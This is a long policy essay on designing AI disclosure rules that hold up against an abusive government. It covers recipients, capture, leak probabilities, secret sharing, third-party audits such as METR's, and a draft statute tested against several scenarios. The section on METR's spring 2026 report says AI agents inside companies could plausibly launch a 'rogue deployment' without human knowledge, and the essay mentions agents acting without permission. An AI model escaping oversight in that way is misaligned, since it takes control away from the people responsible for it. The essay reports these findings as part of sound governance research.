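Protecting every conversation with a journalist would alarm companies with real secrets to keep, but a law can protect only some of those conversations. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who go public after official channels have failed to act, normally within three months. It also protects people who go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe the authority they would report to is colluding with the wrongdoer. An American law could copy that exception and add a separate, secure route to Congress for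 classified information.

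## Combining several independent recipients

The president's party may control a congressional committee, and a court can't act until someone brings a case. A disclosure rule can compensate for these weaknesses by requiring that the same report go to several recipients, so that an abusive executive has to stop all of them. But each extra copy increases the risk of a leak, and extra recipients add little if one order from the president can silence them all.

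### Two theories of capture

Most theory on this subject is about companies winning over their regulators. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, in *Tripartism* (1991), proposed giving a public-interest group, such as an environmental charity, three powers. It would see everything the regulator sees, take part when the regulator negotiates with a company, and be able to sue the company on the same terms as the regulator. The argument goes like this:

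1. A company wants a lenient regulator and can offer something in return, such as a future job or an easy working relationship.
2. The offer is worth making only if nobody else can expose or undo the leniency. Once a group has the same file and can sue, the company has to win over the group as well.
3. The company might manage that too. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want other groups to compete for the position, so that a group that has grown too friendly can lose it.

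They accept that an overzealous group could attack companies that were cooperating, and that companies would then volunteer less.

The same reasoning works when the president does the corrupting. An official who buries a report gains nothing if a group outside the government has a copy and can go to court. But it matters who picks the group, because a president who could choose it would choose a friendly one.

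*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, divides the regulator's powers. In the model, a company earns extra profit by hiding facts about its costs. A regulator who discovers those facts can demand a share of the profit for keeping quiet, so the public has to pay the regulator enough to make honesty more attractive. If two regulators each learn part of the truth and neither knows what the other has found, a corrupt deal is harder to strike because neither can be sure what its silence is worth. The public can then pay less to keep them honest.

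Ayres and Braithwaite would give each recipient the same information, while Laffont and Martimort would divide it among them. Shared information is hard to suppress but easy to leak. Dividing it makes each recipient less dangerous, but they may miss a warning because each has only part of the information. For example, if one recipient knows that an intelligence agency has a new model and another knows that the company removed some safeguards from one version of its model, neither may realise that the two facts are related.

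Both arguments are theoretical, and both hold only if the recipients have separate interests. A president who commands two agencies can order them to pool what they know and tell nobody else.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a report contains a true warning of abuse. Each recipient has probability p = 0.4 of acting on it, for instance by holding a hearing or going to court, and probability q = 0.05 of leaking the report. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

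If each recipient has a 0.4 chance of acting and a 0.05 chance of leaking, then with three independent recipients the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 0.784, and the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − (1 − 0.05)³ = 0.143. Using three recipients instead of one therefore almost doubles the chance of action and almost triples the chance of a leak.

Suppose all three recipients are federal agencies, and there is a 0.3 chance of a common failure, such as a presidential order that silences them all. The chance of action falls to 0.7 × 0.784 = 0.549. Replacing one agency with a recipient outside the president's reach adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, because that recipient still acts with probability 0.4 if the order comes. This brings the total to 0.669. There are still three copies, so the leak risk does not change.

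| Recipients | Chance that someone acts | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| One, with no common failure | 0.400 | 0.050 |
| Three, with no common failure | 0.784 | 0.143 |
| Three, all within the president's reach | 0.549 | 0.143 |
| Three, one of them out of reach | 0.669 | 0.143 |
| Three, two of them out of reach | 0.741 | 0.143 |
| Ten, all within the president's reach | 0.696 | 0.401 |

Ten agencies under the president are only slightly more likely to act than three recipients, one of which is beyond the president's reach, and they leak about 40% of the time. Adding more agencies cannot raise the chance of action above 70%, because the order silences them all in the other 30% of cases.

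The calculation assumes that recipients are as willing to act when others have the same information as when they alone have it. In practice, each may wait for another to take the political risk. If this cut each recipient's chance of acting from 0.4 to below about 0.16, a response would be less likely with three recipients than with one. A rule can counter this by requiring one named recipient to respond by a fixed date and requiring that the others be told whether it did.

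The leak figures are for a single report. If the same odds applied independently to each of four quarterly reports, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 46%. Attackers also target careful organisations. METR (2026) disclosed that in March thieves stole a key to the account it uses to access public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. They failed, and METR believes nobody got any sensitive information in either incident, but it considered both near misses.

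### Causes that silence several recipients

A drafter should count both the recipients and the ways they can fail together. The table lists the main causes of such failures.

| Cause | Recipients it can silence or mislead | Recipients that may still act |
|---|---|---|
| The president gives an order or dismisses officials | All federal agencies | States, foreign regulators, committees, courts, outside auditors |
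| Officials classify the subject of the report | Federal agencies, states, foreign regulators, auditors without clearance | Committees and courts, if the law lets the company send them classified material |
| Congress overrides state AI laws | State offices | Everyone else |
| The company stops cooperating | Evaluators and foreign institutes that rely on voluntary access | Anyone with a legal right to the information |
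| The company sends a false report | Everyone who reads it | Auditors who examine the company's own records, and employees who know the truth |

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest that different government bodies might receive different kinds of information. They want recipients that are secure, technically competent, able to act and independent. The American bodies they name include the AI Safety Institute, two White House bodies, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the FTC. For a rule meant to keep working under an abusive president, these bodies amount to about one recipient, because since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss the head of every one of them. The White House has already stopped the renamed safety institute from publishing.

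### What METR learned in spring 2026

Outside evaluators take no orders from the president, and some of them understand AI better than most officials do. METR's work in 2026 gives a good idea of what an evaluator can find out and what companies remove from the findings before anyone else reads them.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on the industry. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents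 lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' defences, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a real improvement on earlier arrangements. They had other ways to influence it:

- A company could withdraw at any time before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not tell anyone.
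- A company could redact or anonymise any non-public fact about itself. METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR depends on good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

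The right to leave silently is the most serious of these for a disclosure rule. A company with something to hide could have taken part for weeks, seen where the questions were heading and dropped out, and readers would never have known.

Secrecy also made the work harder inside METR. Cotra, who worked on the report, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR got them. For months, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss everything. When they could talk to more colleagues, many new considerations came up. One employee, who was testing a company's internal monitoring, kept a poker face in meetings with his own manager for three weeks. Restricting information this way reduces the risk of a leak, but it also makes a recipient less likely to understand what it has been told, which lowers p in the calculation above.

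### What Anthropic removed in the autumn

Later in the year, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like". The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

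METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in speed.

The access let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of two in the public version of its August risk report. In the private version, Anthropic was less certain and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, using numbers available only in the private version.

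METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic controlled which evidence readers could see and removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

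The terms still depend on the company and can vary within weeks. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, and METR reports that the process did not change its conclusions. METR has also published unfavourable verdicts, including a May finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey (METR, 2026).

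As a check on an abusive executive, METR has the advantage that the president cannot dismiss its staff. It doesn't need the companies' money either, since METR's *Updates* list about $71 million in funding commitments raised over six months. But the companies can end its access whenever they like, and a president could press them to do so. Its assessments have also been about AI systems escaping control and how much AI speeds up research, so METR might never learn that an intelligence agency had its own version of a model. Even if it did, the company could redact the finding.

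A law could remove some of these weaknesses by giving evaluators a right of access that neither the company nor the executive branch can withdraw. It could also let an evaluator take redacted evidence of government abuse to a congressional committee in a closed session. Evaluators already talk to legislators in public. METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee in September about incidents in which AI agents had acted without permission (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026)). But what such a witness can say still depends on the agreements with the companies.

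### Auditors under the White House accord and Illinois's SB 315

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding.

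Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and will presumably pay it, and the auditor reports to members of the company's board. The findings do not go to Congress, a state or the public. They do not go to the White House either, which limits what the executive learns automatically. But if an auditor discovered that the government was misusing a model, the board would have to decide whether to tell anyone, and its company might depend on government contracts and export licences.

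The companies later agreed with the president's own AI task force to hire their auditors by December 31, but they have no deadline for finishing the audits, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord also doesn't define auditor qualifications or independence, or say how to deal with conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells audits of this kind and would benefit from stricter standards, but the criticism is fair because a consultancy could help design a company's controls and then be paid to approve them. Anthropic's own criteria are stricter than the accord's, since they rule out evaluators that hold equity in the company.

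Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A company cannot quietly withdraw from a legally required audit, as it could from METR's spring assessment, and Illinois officials do not answer to the president. But when a law requires an audit, the company normally chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the company.

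An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much an auditor's independence matters. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) examined a reform that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors became far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. The reform changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. AI safety tests are also much harder to repeat than pollution readings.

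For AI, a legislature or a court could keep a list of qualified auditors and assign them, and a levy on developers could pay their fees. The executive should not control the list or the fund, because an auditor who hopes for another assignment will try to please whoever assigns the work. Auditors should also have to send their findings directly to at least one recipient outside both the company and the executive.

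### State and foreign regulators

State offices are good additional recipients because different voters choose the governors and attorneys general who run them. A report held in both California and New York is much harder to suppress than one with two copies in Washington. But Congress could override all the states' AI laws at once, and no state can lawfully demand material the president has classified. If the states exchanged reports through a single secure platform, as one proposal for New York suggests, one break-in could expose every copy.

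The president does not command foreign regulators, and an American statute that overrides state law would not bind them. The European AI Office already receives model reports, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests models. But the executive can still obstruct them. It might try to apply export controls to a technical report, as it did to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

A recent exchange in London shows how little a foreign legislature can get by asking. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's November assessment. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head in the UK and Ireland, refused, saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy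 was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent the company from showing it to the committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by December 11.

Byrne's distinction is sound, and it applies equally to committees in Washington. A disclosure law meant to get a report to foreign legislators should name them as recipients, because a company can refuse a voluntary request.

There are also good reasons not to send everything abroad. A foreign government may want the capability for its own spies, and may itself be abusive. Americans could reasonably object to a company telling another country how their military uses AI, and a president could dismiss a warning from the EU as interference. Foreign regulators are better suited to receive reports on what a company's own models can do and how well its safeguards work. Facts about American military or intelligence use should go to American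 recipients outside the executive branch.

Recipients can also become dependent on each other unintentionally. METR says it works with Britain's AI Security Institute, gives technical help to the European AI Office and belongs to a Californian cybersecurity task force. The more these bodies rely on METR's expertise, the more likely they are to repeat its mistakes, and the more they all lose if the companies end its access. At least one recipient should have technical staff who reach their own conclusions.

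### Rival companies

Researchers at a competing developer may be the best-qualified readers. They know how to train frontier models and which claims are implausible. Cotra thinks they also have the best incentives to call out a company that breaks the spirit of a rule.

Kolt and colleagues propose that governments receive all the information, including details of current and planned training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks, accidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Developers would get these reports only if they contributed their own, which rewards joining and prevents free-riding. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. A new method for making a model behave well, for example, reduces risk and also reveals how the company trains its models.

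Competitors would be useful for spotting a secret loyalty or a false claim about safety, but they are unreliable allies against the government. They also want federal contracts, so the threat of losing them could silence several companies at once. A company might even use a rival's report to win the executive's favour. The export-control order of June 2026 followed a warning from Amazon, which shows how quickly one company's finding about another's safeguards can lead to government action. Regular exchanges between competitors could also help them coordinate prices or slow each other down, so a law would have to limit what they may discuss.

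Companies should tell their rivals about weaknesses that the rivals' models may share and about accidents that others could prevent. They should leave out unfixed flaws that would help someone attack a particular company's systems. A rule should never count rivals among the recipients who must raise the alarm about the executive.

### Requiring two of three to agree

If several recipients have the report, the rule must still specify who may publish it. Suppose there are three independent recipients, each with a 0.4 probability of voting to publish a report that reveals real abuse and a 0.05 probability of wrongly voting to publish one that should stay secret.

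If any one of them can publish alone, justified release has a probability of 0.784 and wrongful release 0.143. If two of the three have to agree, the figures become:

- justified release: 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352
- wrongful release: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007

The vote cuts the probability of wrongful publication by a factor of about twenty, but it also cuts the probability of justified publication by more than half, to 0.352. That is lower than the 0.4 a single recipient would achieve alone. A majority vote strengthens whatever tendency the voters have. If each recipient recognised real abuse and voted to publish with probability 0.7, at least two of the three would do so with probability 0.784. A drafter who wants a vote should therefore first make the recipients more likely to act, for example by giving them technical staff, a deadline and legal protection.

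Failures that affect several recipients at once matter more under a vote. If there is a 0.3 chance that the president silences all three recipients, the probability of justified release falls to 0.7 × 0.352 = 0.246. Moving one recipient out of the president's reach doesn't help, because one vote is not enough. Moving two out of reach raises the probability to 0.294. So a two-of-three rule needs at least two recipients whom the executive cannot command.

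The low figure for wrongful release also depends on the recipients making mistakes independently. If one forged document fooled all three, they would probably vote the same way, and the vote would offer little protection.

Any one recipient should be able to publish facts whose secrecy mainly helps an abuser, such as which agencies have a model and whether their version has fewer safeguards. Publishing trade secrets and technical details should require a vote of the recipients, because wrongful publication does lasting harm. Both rules should cover only publication. Each recipient should stay free to question officials, open an investigation or go to court without asking the others.

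### Secret sharing and escrow

A voting rule relies on recipients to obey it, since each has a copy of the report and could publish it without a vote. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, can enforce the rule. The company encrypts the report and splits the decryption key into shares.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three recipients should be able to recover it. The company draws a line that starts at height 7 and rises by a randomly chosen amount, say 3, at each step. It tells the first recipient the height after one step (10), the second the height after two steps (13) and the third the height after three (16). Any two recipients can draw the line through their points and trace it back to 7. One recipient alone has a single point, and lines through it could start at any height. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around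 like a clock, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

With secret sharing, one careless or disloyal recipient cannot leak the report. If each recipient loses control of its share with probability 0.05, independently of the others, an outsider obtains two shares with probability 0.007, compared with a leak risk of 0.143 when each recipient has a readable copy. But the recipients cannot read the report before deciding whether to open it, so they need a readable summary, and someone has to check that the file contains what the company claims before the company encrypts it. An auditor would be suited to writing the summary and checking the file.

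The choice of who holds the shares matters as much as the mathematics. In a two-of-three scheme, an executive that controls two holders can read the report secretly or block its release by telling both to refuse. With five holders and a threshold of three, it would need to control three to do either. Secret sharing cannot make the holders release the report, so a drafter who fears silence more than leaks might prefer automatic publication.

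Information escrow deals with people's fear of being the first to speak. As *Information Escrows* (Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, 2012) describes it, someone deposits an allegation with a trusted intermediary, which passes it on only if another person makes a matching one. Callisto, an American nonprofit, has used this idea for reports of sexual assault, so that victims of the same person can find out about one another.

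An engineer at a developer and an official at an agency might each suspect that someone had removed the legal safeguards from a government model. Each might stay silent rather than report alone. An escrow run by a court or a legislature could hold both statements and alert a committee when the second arrived. The executive would not learn about a concern that only one person had reported. The escrow would need clear rules for what counts as a match, since two people may describe the same project in different words. It would also need an exception for urgent warnings, because a second witness may never come forward.

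## Writing the rule and testing it against an abusive government

A hybrid rule has to specify, for each fact, who receives it, by what date, and when its secrecy ends. In a hypothetical case, an American developer notices on March 1 that an unreleased model is doing much of the company's research with little human help. On March 10, a federal security agency gets early access to a version of the model that refuses fewer requests. Under current American law, the developer might have to send a state office a confidential summary about the model, but it probably wouldn't have to report the agency's access to anyone outside the executive branch.

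### The draft rule

| Information | Who receives it | Deadline | When it becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the model automates much of the company's research, roughly how much, and since when | Everyone | 5 days | At once |
| The agency's name, the date and general purpose of its access, the fact that its version refuses less, and both versions' rules on obedience, legality and surveillance | Everyone | 5 days | At once |
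| Model report: exact share of computing power used internally, test results, share of changes that humans review, outline of the safeguards | Federal testing centre, state attorney general, congressional committees | 10 days | After two years |
| Government-access report: how the agency's version differs, how it did in tests, which offices have it and for what tasks | Congressional committees, a federal court, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) | 10 days | After 180 days |
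| Sealed annex: how the company weakened the refusals, and flaws it has not yet repaired | The same court, and outside testers whom the court admits | 10 days | Flaws 30 days after repair; the method never |
| Model weights, and the names of staff who objected | Nobody | None | Never |

The developer publishes the first two items itself. The committees are the intelligence committees of both houses, and the chair and senior minority member of each get their own copies. In the invented case, the public learns of the agency's access by March 15, the outside recipients have the details by March 20, and the government-access report becomes public on September 16.

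Eight clauses make the schedule work:

1. Every recipient of a report gets the same file on the same day, and the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the file.
2. No official may order, contract for or request silence towards another recipient. The developer must tell every recipient about any attempt.
3. Every redaction carries a written reason and identifies whoever proposed it. If nobody publishes a reason within ten days, the redaction lapses, unless it hides a person's name.
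4. When the developer withholds something, it publishes a notice giving the type of information, the legal ground and the date on which the secrecy ends.
5. No report names employees.
6. Confidential reports become public on the scheduled date unless the court finds clear and convincing evidence of a specific harm. The court can extend secrecy by up to 180 days at a time.
7. Officials may not punish a developer for filing or publishing. If they act against it within 90 days of a notice about government access, they must give the court written reasons, and the action lapses after 14 days unless the court confirms it.
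8. The developer files every three months even if it has nothing to report, and an auditor assigned by the court checks the filings against the company's records.

### Telling the public that something is missing

Some policies, such as tapping a particular spy's phone, fail if officials have to defend them in public. In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) argues that citizens should decide openly what kinds of thing officials may keep secret, even though they cannot see the secrets themselves. He calls this "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The notice clause applies this principle to individual reports. Congress decides in public which facts a developer may withhold, and the developer then announces each time it does so.

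*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) explains why the announcement matters. A secret is shallow if the public knows that officials are hiding something and can roughly guess what. It is deep if a small group of similar officials hides even its existence. People can challenge a shallow secret by suing, asking questions or requesting records, but they can't do any of this with a deep one. A Freedom of Information Act request, for example, has to describe the records it seeks, which people can't do if they don't know the model exists.

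*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) defends state secrecy but accepts this limit. It argues that citizens can authorise policies without knowing the details, much as they accept laws they have not read. But the argument covers only shallow secrets, those the public knows exist, because people cannot be bound to respect a restriction that nobody has told them about. The paper also criticises Thompson for leaving it unclear which democratic values are supposed to justify secrecy as well as openness. The criticism of the theory is fair, but a drafter can use the principle without resolving it.

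A vague notice would be close to useless. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government kept military secrets, but Pozen points out that this gave them no real warning of its radiation experiments on human subjects. In the invented case, a notice that said only "some government uses withheld" would fail in the same way. An adequate notice would disclose that a security agency has a version that refuses fewer requests, that the agency asked the company to withhold the purpose, and that the secrecy ends on September 16.

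Pozen also thinks notice is worth much more before a decision than after it. The draft allows notice up to five days after access begins, which is late by that standard. Requiring notice beforehand would let the public object in time, but would also make an honest agency wait during an emergency.

Pozen would also have officials disclose how they interpret the law, because what a president believes the law allows is a good guide to what the president might do. A 2008 law already requires the attorney general to give four congressional committees the surveillance court's significant interpretations of the surveillance statute. The court in the draft rule should likewise send the committees its full reasons whenever it extends secrecy, and publish an outline of them.

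### Identical copies and the ban on silence orders

Any change to a file changes its fingerprint, a short string that recipients can compare over the phone without exchanging the report. A committee that received a softened version would therefore find out in minutes. If a report is short, an outsider could guess its text and check the guess against the fingerprint. The developer should prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before calculating the fingerprint.

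The ban on silence orders covers contracts because California's SB 53 gives way to federal contracts that conflict with it. It covers requests because a company that depends on federal business may comply without an order. A request made by phone leaves little trace, however, and the developer may comply without telling anyone. Pozen's point about officials' reporting duties also applies here. Outsiders may never learn of a breach, but whoever commits it has broken the law, which makes the secrecy riskier and strengthens the position of anyone who later tries to punish the breach.

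### Written reasons for redactions

A recent American law shows how badly a duty to explain redactions can go when the executive has to carry it out. In November 2025, the *Epstein Files Transparency Act* gave the Justice Department 30 days to release its records on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who died in jail in 2019. The House passed the bill 427–1, the Senate passed it unanimously, and President Trump signed it. The law required the department to justify every redaction in writing, publish the justifications in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and send them to Congress.

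The department began releasing documents hours before the deadline. It released only a fraction of them, many heavily redacted, and did not explain every redaction in writing, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Epstein files deadline is long gone*. The news site NOTUS reported that it then missed the deadline for explaining the redactions. On February 14, 2026, it sent lawmakers a six-page letter about redactions in a collection of millions of pages and maintained that it had complied with the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Tells Lawmakers Epstein File Redactions Complied With Law* (2026). The Department of Justice's public account of the redactions, in its *Report Under Public Law 119-38* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on August 27, more than nine months after the president signed the law.

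Millions of pages take time to review, so the delay does not prove bad faith. But the law relied on the department to explain itself, and a redaction stayed in place even if no one had explained it. Under the draft rule, the developer publishes the reasons, and an unexplained redaction lapses. The rule makes an exception for names because a release can also redact too little. ABC7's *Judge orders DOJ to turn over some unredacted Epstein files* reported that Democratic lawmakers criticised unnecessary redactions in the Epstein release and also said the department had failed to hide some victims' names.

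### Automatic publication

The best American precedent for a fixed release date is the U.S. Congress' *President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992*. Its main features were:

- Agencies could postpone a record's release only with clear and convincing evidence of one of five listed harms.
- A board of five private citizens, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, reviewed the postponements.
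- Each continued postponement needed an unclassified reason in the Federal Register.
- Every record had to become public in full after 25 years unless the president certified that an identifiable harm outweighed the public interest.
- Agencies could not withhold records created outside the government, apart from names. A similar clause in an AI law would cover a developer's reports.

The president's power to extend secrecy was the weak point. Presidents Trump and Biden both postponed releases after the 25-year deadline passed in October 2017, and the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *State of JFK Releases 2026* describes records that have only now become available. It also lists as missing 17 months of one CIA officer's reports, which the agency suggests may never have existed. The draft rule therefore gives a court the power to extend secrecy and requires copies in several places from the start,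 so that an agency cannot lose the only one.

The Netherlands also has to declassify old files after 25, 50 or 75 years, and Poland reviews its classified documents every five years. Such schedules help historians, but *The People’s Right to Know and State Secrecy* notes that late disclosure leaves little chance to remedy anything. An AI model may be obsolete within a year. The 180 days in the draft match the period after which a president must reconsider limiting notice of a covert action to eight legislators. To keep the agency's access secret for a full presidential term, officials would have to persuade the court about eight times.

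If the court does nothing, the report becomes public, because otherwise an overloaded or frightened court could prolong the secrecy by not deciding. Congress also has to set the dates before developers file anything, to avoid claims for compensation over trade secrets.

### Keeping employees out of the files

The Kennedy law lets agencies withhold the name of a living informant if disclosure would pose a substantial risk of harm. The draft goes further and never collects the names of employees who objected. It allows only a company-wide count, because a count for one small team would be almost as revealing as a name. Any number below five appears as "fewer than five". Employees who want to speak to a committee or the state attorney general can still do so directly.

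### An honest executive facing a foreign spy

Suppose foreign spies have broken into several federal departments, and the agency wants the less restricted model to help find them. The executive is doing its job, but the rule hinders it, because by March 15 the spies can read on the developer's website that the agency has a powerful new tool.

The general description of the purpose protects some of the operation, and the sealed annex protects the technical details. If the agency's name would reveal too much, the agency can ask the court to hide it. Five days may be too short for a ruling, so the draft needs a provision that a request delays publication of the disputed item once, for 14 days. The notice that something is missing still appears on time. That notice is the clause that fails to protect the honest executive, because even the shortest version tells the spies that some agency has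 received something.

How much this matters depends on what the spies already assume. Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, argues that the need to protect intelligence methods varies, partly because adversaries often already know about them in general terms. A foreign service presumably expects American agencies to use the best American models, so learning the agency's name and the date of access would help it a little. It would gain far more from learning what the model was looking for, which the court can keep secret.

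The other drawbacks are harder to reduce. Six recipients hold the government-access report, counting the four legislators separately. If each copy has the illustrative 5% risk of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is about 26%. Developers give agencies early access voluntarily, and some may refuse if it means publicity. An honest executive could then lose a tool it needs. A law that applies to every developer makes publication less embarrassing for any one of them, but some may still refuse.

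### An executive that buries the report

Suppose the president's officials tell the federal testing centre to ignore the model report and publish nothing about it, much as they stopped the centre's public reports in 2026. The rule still works well because the state attorney general and the committees have the same file, and the public already knows about the model. The government-access report never goes to the centre, and nobody in the executive has to approve publication on the release dates.

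Officials could also try to hide a warning among hundreds of trivial reports. Pozen cautions that very numerous or detailed reporting duties burden the legislators who must process the results. The draft limits this risk by keeping the list short and requiring the developer, rather than an agency, to write each report.

The rule fails most seriously if the developer helps the executive. If a few people at the company agree to give the agency the model and file nothing, the recipients have no report to compare. The company must still state in its quarterly filing which agencies have access, so to hide the arrangement it would have to falsely answer "none". The auditor might find the agency's account in the company's records, or an engineer might see the false answer and contradict it, but neither may happen if the group is small and controls the records.

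### An executive that punishes the developer

The developer publishes its notice on March 15. On March 18 the executive cancels the developer's contracts and imposes export controls on the model. Under the draft, officials must give the court their reasons, and both measures lapse on April 1 unless the court confirms them.

This clause would help against formal measures that take weeks to do their damage, but it would work poorly against fast ones. In June 2026 Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw two models, and a developer that lost its customers for 14 days might never win some of them back. The clause is also weak against measures that leave no document for a judge to examine. Officials could stop returning the company's calls, give the next contract to a rival, or open an investigation on day 91. Because judges defer to the government on national security, the court might also confirm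 the measures.

The duty to publish itself gives a company a little protection, because officials have less reason to single it out for doing what the law also requires of its competitors.

This clause also burdens an honest executive branch. Suppose the agency's early tests show that the developer's security is dangerously poor. Officials can act at once, but they have to defend the action in court within two weeks, when their evidence may still be thin. A careless company might time a notice to make enforcement harder. The 90-day limit reduces this burden. The period runs from notices about government access, not from the quarterly filings, because otherwise it would never end.

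### An executive that classifies everything

Officials classify the agency's access, its version of the model and all its tests, and warn the developer that publishing any of this is a crime. The duty to file with the committees and the court should survive, provided the statute expressly authorises the company to send them classified material. The bare notice should also survive if Congress fixes its wording in the statute and bars agencies from classifying it. The agency's name and purpose would disappear from the developer's website, at least for a time. But the secret would still be shallow, because the public could see what kind of information was missing and when the secrecy was due to end.

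The draft can borrow a phrase from the Epstein law, which let the Justice Department withhold national security information only if it was "in fact properly classified". A judge applying that phrase can ask whether the material meets the criteria for classification, even if it is already marked classified. The state attorney general's copy of the model report is more vulnerable to a classification claim. The developer wrote the report about its own work, which is normally outside the classification system, but officials might claim that the agency's contract brought some of the research under that system.

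A president might argue that Congress cannot interfere with the control of secrets. Pozen found in 2010 that the Supreme Court had never recognised a presidential power over secrecy that Congress could not touch. The Court has since enlarged the president's power over officials in *Trump v. Slaughter*, so a drafter should treat Pozen's finding as a good argument for Congress's power, not as settled law. The case could also take years, since Twitter's dispute over a few totals lasted almost a decade. If judges froze publication while a case was pending, the automatic release dates would have no effect, so the statute should limit any freeze to the items in dispute and to one 180-day period.

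### An executive that controls the legislature and obeys few court orders

Most of the rule fails here because the committee chairs hold no hearings. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* describes this danger in parliamentary systems, where members of the governing party may be unwilling to criticise a minister. It cites Germany, where the chair of the oversight body rotates between the majority and the opposition. Congress is unlikely to adopt that, but the draft could let the senior minority member demand one closed hearing on each report. A determined majority could still change the rule or repeal the whole disclosure law.

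Even if the court refuses to extend secrecy, the executive could tell the developer to stay silent. The company would then have to choose between a judge's order and officials who can ruin it, and many companies would obey the officials. The GAO can write a report but cannot force anyone to act on it. When its head's term ends, the president can nominate a successor and a friendly Senate can confirm that person.

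A few parts of the rule still work. Officials cannot make people forget what the developer published in March. The state attorney general still has the model report and answers to different voters. The minority legislators have their own copies, and the executive cannot prosecute them for reading one aloud in a hearing. The fingerprint becomes more valuable. If somebody releases the government-access report and the White House calls it a forgery, anyone can calculate the report's fingerprint and compare it with the one posted in March.

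The rule therefore has to work before an executive gets this far. Forethought argues that takeovers typically require secrecy because too many people would object if they knew. If so, early notices would make a takeover harder to prepare, but they would not stop a popular president who acted openly.

### Signs that the rule is failing

Abuse would probably show up first as small departures from the schedule. These deserve attention:

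- Reports arrive late, or in the last hours before a deadline with little in them that is new. NOTUS reported that most of the first Epstein documents were already public.
- Several developers redact the same passages in the same words. They may share a law firm, or an official may have supplied the text.
- The reasons for redactions merely repeat the wording of the statute.
- A recipient that used to publish stops, or goes for months without a permanent head, as the federal testing centre did in 2026.
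- Every filing lists "none" under government access while contracts or news stories suggest otherwise.
- The court grants every extension, especially if its published reasons hardly change.
- Reports grow longer and contain more boilerplate, as bank regulators' orders did after 1989.
- The number of employees who objected falls to zero soon after a company replaces staff with AI systems.

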